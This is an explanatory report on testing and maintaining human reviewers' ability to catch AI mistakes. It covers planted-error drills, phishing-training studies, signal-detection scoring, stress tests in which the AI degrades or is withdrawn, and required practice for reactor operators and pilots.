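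The result can also depend on who runs the test. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that pass rates from one of the Transportation Security Administration's covert testing programmes were unreliable. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, screeners had done much better when the agency's own officers at local airports ran the tests than when outside contractors did. Local screeners may have recognised the testers or heard that they were coming. The article recommends that such tests be independent and unannounced. GAO also found that some airports had not submitted complete results from the projected images, which made it harder for the agency to use them to improve training.

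### Planted faults in software

Programmers have used planted faults to evaluate their tests since the 1970s. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and run the program's automatic tests on every copy. If a faulty copy passes, the tests have a gap. Gan and Gan cite this practice as a precedent for planting errors in front of people. The precedent supports the logic of the measurement, but people, unlike automatic tests, can get tired, recognise a drill or resent being tricked.

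Planted errors can also help an organisation estimate how many real ones it has missed:

total real errors ≈ real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

The estimate could show whether the 80 recorded errors in the earlier example reflect a better system, with 20 errors undetected, or worse reviewers, with 120 undetected.

Planted errors give an accurate estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss only if both kinds are equally hard to catch. If reviewers caught 80 real errors, which was 40 percent of the total, but caught 80 percent of the planted ones because they looked artificial, the organisation would estimate 20 undetected errors when there were 120.

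### Do phishing exercises change behaviour?

Many companies send their staff fake scam emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. Hunter and colleagues regard reliance drills as a more general form of this practice, which researchers have tested in large trials.

The most informative study is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. It followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing emails in 2023. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, an error page with no training. Averaged over the ten emails, the control group clicked about 13.8 percent of the time and the trained groups 1.7 percentage points less. By the end, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

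The training had little chance to work because only people who clicked received it, a median of 10 percent per exercise, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

An earlier randomised study of about 14,000 employees, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that voluntary training might do harm. In the group that received training, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group that didn't. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller study from the same research group, found that training had a small benefit, but people who only received a warning about the consequences of future failures did just as well. Ho and colleagues interpret this to mean that the reminder helped more than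 the training content.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 phishing exercises among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake with no consequences can embolden people. Training pages that made an emotional appeal or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

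These results suggest that a drill and a short warning are unlikely to fix over-reliance. They don't show that the fake emails are useless, because in Ho's trial the control group received them too. A reliance drill could also give better feedback than a web page that people close within seconds. For example, a senior doctor could go through the mistake with the person who missed it and tell those who caught it that they were right, though nobody has tested whether this works.

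The fake emails also varied widely in difficulty. Only 1.8 percent of recipients fell for one about a password, while 30.8 percent fell for one about holiday policy. An organisation that compares its staff's results with a baseline month, as the year-long programme in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) did, could easily mistake a batch of easier emails for an improvement in its staff. Organisers of AI drills can avoid this by randomly assigning similar planted errors to different months, or by keeping a comparison group.

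### How to score a test

A fair test includes clean cases as well as planted errors, so that it also measures false alarms. Gan and Gan recommend testing reviewers without the AI, reviewers with the AI, and the AI alone on the same kinds of case, then calculating d′ for each. In their model, d′² measures how much evidence a reviewer has, so the difference between the aided and unaided d′² is how much the AI adds. If the reviewers use the AI's evidence well, and that evidence is independent of their own, the difference should equal the AI's own d′².

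Suppose a software team uses an AI checker to help review code changes. The first three rows below follow from Gan and Gan's example, and the last describes a hypothetical team that uses the same checker less.

| All at a 5% false-alarm rate | Planted errors caught | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without the AI | 50.0% | 1.64 | 2.71 |
| AI alone | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Reviewers with the AI, all evidence used | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |
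| Reviewers with the AI, some evidence lost | 82.0% | 2.56 | 6.55 |

The reviewers' own skill adds little to the team in the last row, which barely outperforms the AI. The AI has added only 3.84 to the reviewers' d′² instead of 6.25. The team's manager might still be satisfied, because the team catches more errors than either the reviewers or the AI alone.

Such a shortfall can mean that reviewers defer to the AI, or that they and the AI often miss the same errors. If reviewers working alone catch many of the planted errors that the AI misses, but catch far fewer of them with the AI on, they are probably deferring. If they miss those errors even when working alone, their misses overlap with the AI's, and telling them to be more sceptical won't help much. Part of the shortfall may also come from the display, because a checker that shows only "pass" or "fail" leaves out its confidence level.

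*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for calibrating AI judgement in science, plants a single error in a verified reference and compares a neutral condition with one that explicitly calls for an audit. The same comparison with human reviewers would show whether they can find an error when told to look for one but miss it in routine work. If so, they need more vigilance rather than more skill.

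Organisations should repeat the AI's own test on fresh cases from current work. If its d′ falls, it has begun to miss errors it used to catch, and the test can reveal this before anyone declares a failure. In Boston, regular tests with a few invented patients who needed a thyroid check could have exposed the faulty alert years earlier.

### How many cases a test needs

Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases gives a standard error of about 0.25 for d′ when reviewers catch half of the errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The 95 percent interval around these reviewers' d′ of 1.64 would run from about 1.15 to 2.14. At the same false-alarm rate, that range corresponds to catching 31 to 69 percent of errors.

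This is too coarse to reveal a gradual loss of skill. In Gan and Gan's model, staff who get no practice or training lose 15 percent of their trained skill in one period, which would lower their hit rate from 50 to about 45 percent and their d′ by only 0.12. Each test would need roughly 3,600 planted errors and 3,600 clean cases for that drop to be twice the standard error of the difference between two tests. After ten periods without practice, most of the skill would be gone and the hit rate would be down to about 21 percent. Only then would two tests with 100 cases of each kind have a reasonable chance of revealing the decline.

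Increasing the number of clean cases to 400, with the same 100 errors, lowers the standard error to 0.16. This helps because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, and a reviewer who wrongly flags 5 percent of clean cases flags only about five in a hundred. But someone has to verify that the clean cases are clean, and in live work nobody has independently checked most of the AI's output.

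An organisation can also combine results from many reviewers. If 36 people each took a test with 100 cases of each kind, their average would be precise enough to show a small decline across the group, but it would not show who had declined. Small tests are therefore better suited to judging whether a department meets a standard than to ranking its members.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

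Gan and Gan accept that planted errors show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error planted, and recommend that an organisation plant the kinds named in its safety claim. A hospital could then say that its doctors catch 80 percent of tenfold dosing errors, but not that they catch 80 percent of AI errors in general.

Organisers can widen the range of planted errors by using mistakes the AI has made, and by letting outsiders who don't know the usual drills choose some of the cases. This still leaves out errors that neither the staff nor the outsiders have imagined. To find those, an organisation needs outcome data or audits of randomly chosen decisions.

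Reusing the AI's real mistakes also makes drills harder to recognise. If no suitable mistakes are available, a language model can write the faulty draft so that it reads like the others. Organisers can check whether this works by asking reviewers afterwards to rate how realistic the planted cases were, as Riz à Porta did. If reviewers can tell which cases were planted, their score will overstate how well they catch real errors.

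### Deceiving colleagues

A covert test deceives people who have done nothing wrong, and Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious if someone could trick them at any moment. Research reviewed by Ho and colleagues links phishing exercises to stress and to fatigue from too many warnings, although many employees welcomed the practice in voluntary interviews.

Organisers can tell reviewers about the programme and keep only the timing secret. At UC San Diego Health, employees knew about the exercises, and the organisation assured them that the results would not affect their employment. The outside researchers saw only anonymous data. A reliance drill can also be less manipulative than a fake email about someone's holidays, because the deception concerns only the professional judgement the reviewer has agreed to exercise.

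A drill for doctors also involves patients, who haven't agreed to take part. The drill in the email example ensures that no patient receives the false advice, but it briefly delays a non-urgent reply.

Protecting employees from punishment may make the drill less effective, if Hydari's group is right that failures without consequences embolden people. The European airport rule is a reasonable compromise. Screeners who do badly must retrain and pass a test before screening again, so failure has consequences even if it isn't treated as misconduct. Since a single missed error is weak evidence, an organisation should require retraining only after a proper test. Harsh penalties would also give local managers a reason to make the drills easy or warn their staff.

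Debriefing matters for learning as well as for trust. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible AI output without checking it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

### When reviewers become too suspicious

People who encounter more AI errors tend to use the AI less, even if it is still worth using. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in an experiment with 577 people, in which an AI that generated diagrams made errors 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. A drill with planted errors could therefore teach doctors to reject good drafts.

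One planted error in a thousand is far below even the lowest rate in that experiment, and reviewers learn from an honest debriefing that the AI did not make the mistake on its own. But organisers shouldn't assume that this is enough. They can check by comparing false-alarm rates on clean cases before and after a drill. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) provides a simple design to follow. Its participants worked on three tasks with planted errors and two without, and the researchers counted unnecessary corrections as well as missed errors. If reviewers catch more errors after a drill but also raise more false alarms, and d′ stays the same, the drill has only made them more suspicious.

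### When only a simulation is safe

Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where misleading the user is never safe. They recommend a dedicated training environment instead. For military operators who watch for threats, they suggest long sessions that reproduce the strain of sustained attention. Nuclear power plants already test reactor operators with simulated emergencies.

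People who know they are in a simulation will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary day, so a good score shows that they can recognise the error, but not that they would notice it at work. A bad score is easier to interpret, because people who miss an error when they expect a test are unlikely to catch it when they don't.

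## Testing what survives when the AI gets worse or is removed

A planted error shows whether reviewers catch a mistake while the AI is otherwise working normally. A stress test temporarily worsens or removes the AI's help and measures how much of the work people can still do.

The result depends on how the AI fails. In an announced outage, the hospital's CT program crashes and everyone knows the radiologists must read scans without it. In a gradual decline, the program gets a little less accurate every month, perhaps because a new scanner produces slightly different images. In a silent fault, the program seems to work normally but has begun to miss one kind of bleed.

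### Measuring loss and recovery

Liu proposes a Resilience Stress Test with four steps. The organisation names the function it wants to protect, such as correct diagnosis, and measures how well people perform it. It then worsens the AI in a specified way and tracks how far performance falls and how much it recovers.

If q₀ is performance before the change and q(t) is performance at a later time t, normalised performance is

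p(t) = q(t) / q₀

A value of 1 means that people do as well as before, and 0.5 means half as well. Two figures summarise what happens after the change:

deepest loss = 1 − lowest value of p(t)

retained function = 1 − average shortfall

The shortfall at any time is 1 − p(t), or zero if people do better than before. Retained function accounts for how long the shortfall lasts, because a brief dip and a long collapse can have the same lowest point.

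Liu reused data from five short public experiments with 1,074 participants in total, and had looked at the data while developing the method. The results can show that the measures respond sensibly when advice gets worse, but not how people would cope after years of relying on an AI.

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the only experiment with a lasting change in AI quality. A hundred people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether that move was good. For half of the players, 80 percent of the AI's suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20 percent were good in the last ten. The other half had the good and bad periods in reverse order.

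| Puzzles | Good suggestions | Good final moves | Normalised performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (baseline) | 80% | 0.696 | 1 |
| 21–25 | 20% | 0.208 | 0.299 |
| 26–30 | 20% | 0.328 | 0.471 |

The deepest loss is 0.701 (1 − 0.299). Retained function is 0.385 (the average of 0.299 and 0.471), with a 95 percent interval of 0.322 to 0.455.

The fall came in the moves players made after seeing the advice. The moves they chose before seeing it showed no matching drop, so harder puzzles do not explain the fall. Players recovered somewhat in the last five puzzles, but of the 48 whose baseline was high enough to use, only about four got back to 90 percent of it. They had feedback after every final move and a prize for high scores. Reviewers who rarely learn the right answer would probably recover more slowly.

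### What the baseline includes

The baseline for the retained function of 0.385 included the AI's help, so the figure does not show that the players lost most of their own ability. Part of the fall is the loss of that help. The rest, if any, is harm from following bad suggestions, and the score does not separate the two.

The score can therefore be worse for a better AI even if people cope equally well without it. Suppose reviewers get 60 percent of cases right alone, and ignore the AI completely once it fails:

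| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy while the AI works | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy after it fails | 60% | 60% |
| Retained function | 0.86 | 0.63 |

An organisation that chose between these systems on retained function alone would pick the weaker one for no good reason. Liu's protocol also allows unaided performance as the baseline, which avoids the problem. If accuracy after the failure is below what people achieve alone, the advice is doing harm.

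Measured retained function also depends on the baseline period. It rose to 0.443 when Liu used all of the first 20 chess puzzles as the baseline instead of only the second ten.

### One wrong recommendation at a time

Many systems are wrong only occasionally. Liu studied such errors by comparing people's answers before and after they saw the AI's advice, in cases where the AI was wrong.

| Cases where the AI was wrong | Art | Dermatology | Trip planning |
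|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 | 258 |
| Correct before advice | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.473 |
| Correct after advice | 0.340 | 0.439 | 0.457 |
| Change | −0.172 | −0.071 | −0.016 |

In the art study, people who might know nothing about the subject matched pictures to art periods. In the skin study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. The researchers told them the AI was about 80 percent accurate and made it misclassify five images. The dermatologists lost less than the art participants did, but the tasks were so different that expertise may not be the reason.

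Without people's answers from before they saw the advice, a study could easily overstate how much error the AI caused. After seeing the advice, the dermatologists were correct 44 percent of the time on the five lesions the AI misclassified and 70 percent of the time on the others. Before seeing it, they were correct 51 and 67 percent of the time, so most of the 26-point gap came from harder images. In the trip-planning study, final accuracy under wrong advice ranged from 0.209 to 0.721 across six versions of the task, and most of that variation was also present before the advice.

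The dermatology results also show how far an AI could decline before it did more harm than good. Correct advice added about 3.1 correct answers per 100 cases, and wrong advice removed about 7.1. If the dermatologists kept responding in the same way, the gains and losses would cancel out when the AI was right 69 percent of the time. It was right 79 percent of the time in the study, so a decline of ten points would have eliminated its benefit. This estimate is rough, partly because Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some dermatologists recorded as losing a correct answer may only have become less sure of it.

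### Why resisting bad advice can be costly

In the art study, people who stayed accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate on the 19 pictures it got right (correlation −0.42). The likely reason is that participants could not tell good advice from bad, so those who resisted the bad advice tended to resist the good advice too. Participants abandoned a correct first answer 33 percent of the time on average when the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong first answer 31 percent of the time when the AI was right.

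Suppose two people would each get half of the 24 pictures right without the AI. When they disagree with it, the cautious one accepts its answer 20 percent of the time and the trusting one 60 percent, whether or not the answer is right.

| Expected correct answers | Cautious | Trusting |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (5 pictures) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| AI right (19 pictures) | 11.4 | 15.2 |
| All 24 | 13.4 | 16.2 |

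A test with only wrong advice would favour the cautious person, who gets fewer answers right overall. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance with good advice alongside performance with bad advice. The correlation was weaker among the dermatologists, who followed the AI much less. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer only 10 percent of the time.

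### A tutorial that improved self-assessment

Training can improve people's judgement of their own ability without making them better at resisting wrong advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions with an AI's help, and some received a tutorial that explained their mistakes. Liu's reanalysis confirmed that among those who had misjudged their own performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But their accuracy when the AI was wrong hardly changed. The tutorial's estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points (interval −8.9 to +6.0), so a modest benefit remains possible.

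The tutorial may even have harmed people who had underestimated themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* reports that their reliance on the AI became less appropriate afterwards and they performed worse, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. An organisation that judges such training by how well staff know their own limits would see an improvement and miss the drop in performance.

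### Nurses and misleading predictions

Joint Activity Testing, which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed, tests people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. The three researchers describe their largest study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten real intensive-care cases from the past and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked with four kinds of display:

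- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate predictions and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones.

These percentages refer to how clearly participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern 3 points higher for emergencies than for other patients. A 60 percent improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points, and a 100 percent loss would close it. A 120 percent loss would leave them 0.6 points more concerned about the patients who were not in danger. Because the comparison is with people working alone, a loss means that the advice made their judgment worse, not just that it stopped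 helping.

Participants handled some of these cases easily without AI but got them wrong when the prediction was misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that adding annotations to the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support it. Showing reviewers the evidence may therefore help little if a confident answer appears beside it.

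Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people. The figures also describe only the best and worst predictions. If one prediction in ten were as misleading as the worst and the rest as good as the best, participants would still do about 43 percent better on average. A hospital that looked only at that average would miss the danger, so the researchers recommend reporting good, mediocre and bad AI performance separately.

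### Taking the AI away

The simplest stress test is to switch the AI off and tell everyone. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, most of them students, through four days of working without them. The participants kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. Some postponed tasks until the study was over or gave them up, and some accepted lower standards in their writing. They often underestimated how long work would take without AI. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help, although some who did ask found that help more useful than a language model's.

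The study did not score anyone's work, so it cannot show how much quality fell, but it does show how people can get through a short outage without doing their hardest work. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. An organisation that tests itself this way should choose the dates without consulting staff, and count postponed work as well as finished work.

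Governments have occasionally created much larger outages by banning ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that a national ban reduced the productivity of novice software developers by 15.2 percent, and that they had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced developers showed no significant change. But the review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of Italy's April 2023 ban, in which less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Because these results conflict, the bans are weak evidence about how beginners cope. Both studies also measured output rather than whether people could still catch errors, which an organisation needs to know.

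Controlled experiments have also produced conflicting results, perhaps because they test different things after the AI is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. Participants who lost access to AI did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and some of the gains from AI lasted after its removal. But its follow-up questions were about the task people had just completed with AI. Remembering a solution is easier than solving a new problem, and people would mostly face new problems during an outage at work.

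### Declines and silent faults

None of these studies tests a slow decline or a lasting silent fault.

| | Announced outage | Gradual decline | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience Stress Test | Possible, but not in the five datasets | Possible, but the chess AI got worse suddenly | Single wrong recommendations only |
| Joint Activity Testing | Only as a comparison, in the display without AI | Not covered | Single misleading predictions only |
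| Four-day withdrawal | Covered, but without scores | Not covered | Not covered |
| Planted-error drills | Not covered | Not covered | Only the kinds of error planted |

Organisers could test a gradual decline by applying Liu's method to a series of sessions in which the AI is right 95 percent of the time, then 90, then 85. They would record accuracy and when reviewers first said that something had changed. People who adapt to a sudden collapse may not react to a change this small.

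Automatic monitoring may not help either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined long conversations in which a language model became less accurate. In one study, using the old model GPT-4o-mini, the consistency of the answers fell slowly from 0.79 to 0.64, long after most of the accuracy had been lost. None of the detection methods passed any of the paper's three tests of early warning. In the first test, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, before any method had a period of normal performance for comparison. A human stress test could fail in the same way if organisers measured the baseline after the decline had begun.

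To test how radiologists handle a silent fault, organisers could give them several weeks of old scans with a copy of the CT program altered to miss small bleeds. The organisers would measure the share of those bleeds the radiologists catch, how long it takes before somebody reports a pattern, and how many scans have gone through by then. The last two measures are needed because a radiologist might correct each miss and move on, as an auditor might, so that nobody learns that the program is at fault.

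### A test that lasts months

To find out whether reliance itself weakens people's checking, an organisation has to repeat such tests over the period when staff use the AI. Gan and Gan propose introducing the AI to teams one after another in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. Each team takes a test before it gets the AI and further tests at intervals afterwards, always with the AI switched off. The organisation also records how much each team relies on the AI, how much unaided practice and training it gets, and how well it does its routine work.

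In an invented example, the first group of teams gets the AI after the initial test, the second after the three-month test, and the last after the six-month test.

| Errors caught without AI | Start | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teams | 60% | 56% | 51% |
| Second teams | 60% | 61% | 57% |
| Last teams | 60% | 61% | 62% |

Scores have fallen by 9 points in six months in the first teams to get the AI. In the last teams, who have not had it yet, scores have risen by 2 points, perhaps because staff are getting used to the tests. The estimated effect of six months with AI is therefore a loss of 11 points. If the cases had become harder, or staff were tired, the last teams' scores would have fallen too. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group.

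Ordinary outages are a poor substitute for planned tests because, as Gan and Gan point out, a system change or an unusually difficult period of work may disrupt the AI and also make people perform worse.

The timing of each test also matters. A four-week study of people judging misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), tested them before, during and after AI support. Accuracy on new items fell by 7.7 percentage points per step in tests taken straight after AI use, and by 3.5 in tests taken before it. The study attributes part of the larger drop to short-term dependence or fatigue. Low scores at the end of a shift with AI could therefore reflect tiredness rather than lost skill, while a test after a free weekend might not show how people cope when the AI fails halfway through the day. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the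 four-week study had no comparison group without AI, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

Gan and Gan switch the AI off openly in their tests, which covers an announced outage but not silent faults. To cover both, organisers could divide each test into three parts: one with the AI off, one with it working, and one with a version that misses certain errors. They could use old cases so that nobody is at risk. If each part had 100 cases with a planted error and 100 without, the test would need 600 cases, which twenty reviewers could share at 30 each.

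In the staggered design, the comparison ends when the last teams get the AI, so measuring the effect of two years' reliance would mean making some teams wait two years. That is hard to justify if the AI prevents harm. Gan and Gan also suggest randomly assigning some teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline in skill. That comparison can continue after everyone has the AI. It would show whether the training was worth paying for, but not the total skill lost because of the AI.

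## Keeping people able to check

An organisation that finds its reviewers getting worse can make them practise, change the point at which they see the AI's advice, or add another checker. All of these take time, and few are supported by good evidence that they preserve the ability to catch errors.

### Required practice in reactors and cockpits

US law requires some people who supervise automated systems to stay in practice. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, according to *Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working independently again. Operators must also pass a written exam and an annual operating test, which can include recognising alarms and interpreting instrument readings, according to the eCFR.

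Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days, according to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make them under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls this a "routine chore" for relief pilots on international flights.

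Recent practice seems to help. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. But someone can complete a shift or a landing without having to notice that anything is wrong. Airline training had the same gap. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that only 5 of 19 simulator training plans mentioned monitoring, the part of a pilot's job closest to checking an AI. Inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the pilots' spoken call-outs.

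A quota of unaided work would give people little practice on the cases the AI gets wrong in a hospital too. Suppose radiologists each had to read 50 scans a month without the CT program, 10 percent of scans showed a bleed, and the program missed 2 percent of bleeds. Each radiologist would practise on five bleeds a month, but would see one that the program would have missed only about once in ten months.

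### Working back from a detection target

Gan and Gan suggest keeping the structure of the reactor rules (a minimum amount of practice, a regular test and a supervised return) but deriving the minimum from the share of errors that staff must catch. The first step is to find the d′ they need without the AI:

required d′ = z(share of errors to catch) + z(share of correct outputs to leave alone)

To catch 80 percent of errors with a 5 percent false alarm rate, staff need a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish errors from correct outputs) of 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, which is 6.18 when squared. If untrained people start at 0.25 on this squared scale, training and practice must add the other 5.93. Staff who lose 10 percent of that added skill in each period must regain 0.59 per period to stay level.

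The last step converts skill into hours of practice. Suppose tests had shown that an hour of practice adds 0.05 to skill. The second column below covers an organisation whose staff must still catch 80 percent of errors three periods after the AI fails, because help takes four periods to arrive.

| | Catch 80% on the first day | Catch 80% until help arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained skill needed | 5.93 | 8.14 |
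| Errors caught in a test beforehand | 80% | 89% |
| Skill to regain each period | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Practice per period | 12 hours | 16 hours |

The 10 percent loss and the gain per hour are invented. An organisation could estimate its own figures by testing people repeatedly without the AI and recording how much they practise in between. The gain per hour would probably shrink as people improved, so the calculated hours of practice are only a starting point for the next round of tests.

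### Live work and simulation

The simplest form of practice is to do some real work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with rotating staff between aided and unaided versions of a task. If the AI halves the time a case takes, doing a tenth of the cases without it lengthens the total work by 10 percent. People whose cases are in that tenth also lose whatever protection the AI would have given them, unless someone runs the AI on those cases afterwards.

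No one knows how much unaided work is enough to maintain skill. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study were still doing almost half of their diagnostic procedures without AI when their unaided detection fell. If that fall was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it.

Simulation lets an organisation choose the cases, include many of the errors that matter and tell people immediately whether they were right. It doesn't slow individual live cases, but it takes staff away from them. The simulator also has to stay up to date. Under the eCFR rules, a reactor simulator must respond as the real plant would, and its owner must keep testing it and correct any discrepancies. A hospital that trained radiologists on the mistakes of an old CT program might prepare them for errors the new version no longer makes. Gan and Gan caution that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet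 in routine work.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer can get some practice on every case by recording a judgement before the AI's answer appears. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first went through a "cognitive forcing function", a step meant to make them think, such as giving their own answer or waiting for the AI's.

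| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing steps, people regained a little under half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. The steps therefore made people more independent of the AI without clearly making them better at telling good advice from bad. They could still be worth using in an organisation that relies on people to catch rare, serious errors.

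Later studies are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or second. Those who consulted it first scored 3 points higher than those who consulted it second, but the difference could be due to chance. The scores covered all cases, so consulting the AI second may still have helped on the cases the AI got wrong.

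Delayed advice can also come too late to help when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested delayed recommendations in simulated medical emergencies. Only two people switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice, but people moved on before the advice appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions where it would have been correct. They also did so in 31 of the 102 decisions where it would have been wrong.

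Making a judgment before seeing the AI's may not build skill either. Trattner describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. Trainees may therefore learn more from an AI that points out evidence and leaves the conclusion to them.

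### Prompts to reflect

Software can also prompt people to think about an answer it has already shown them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not significantly change how appropriately they relied on the AI.

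The wording of a prompt to reviewers may affect how many errors they catch, but the best wording is hard to predict. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. One prompt asked them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would happen if a step changed. People given the assumptions prompt accepted fewer faulty plans than those given the "what if" prompt, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with none. Participants considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, although it had the worst results in the unadjusted comparison. An organisation should therefore test a prompt on errors it has planted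 before requiring everyone to answer it routinely.

Extra time is not enough either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people spent longer on higher-stakes decisions but tended to follow wrong advice more often.

### A second reader

A second reader can catch errors the first one misses. Suppose each reader catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct outputs, and either reader can stop an output by flagging it. If their judgements are independent, the pair catches 84 percent of errors (1 − 0.4²) and wrongly flags almost 10 percent of correct outputs. If a fifth of the errors are of a kind neither can recognise, and each still catches 60 percent overall, the pair catches only 75 percent.

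Adding a second reader roughly doubles the reading time, so it makes most sense for decisions that could do serious harm. The second reader must work without seeing the first reader's verdict or the AI's, since otherwise the two readers are likely to make the same mistakes.

Airliners already have a second pilot to cross-check the first, but having one doesn't ensure that anyone is checking. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites a 1994 review that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The review doesn't measure how often cross-checking works, because a study of accidents leaves out the flights on which somebody caught the mistake.

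### Making oversight a workable job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's work an overlooked part of AI oversight. Mitchell and colleagues make the most detailed proposals, aimed mainly at people who supervise AI agents. They want developers to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and to let software check anything that requires no judgement. This could save time and attention, provided the actions nobody reviews are harmless. At high-stakes moments, the agent's interface would show the overseer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

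Employers would enforce breaks, share long or high-stakes oversight among several people, and choose overseers who know the work and do not benefit from approving it. They could also watch for signs of fatigue. An overseer may have stopped checking if their reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. If an overseer misses an error planted to test them, the employer could give them a break or retraining.

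Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who knew that short reviews looked bad could leave each case open longer. Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find them.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but it isn't evidence that people won't adapt. Nobody has tried the proposals together in a workplace, so their combined effect on errors and speed is unknown.

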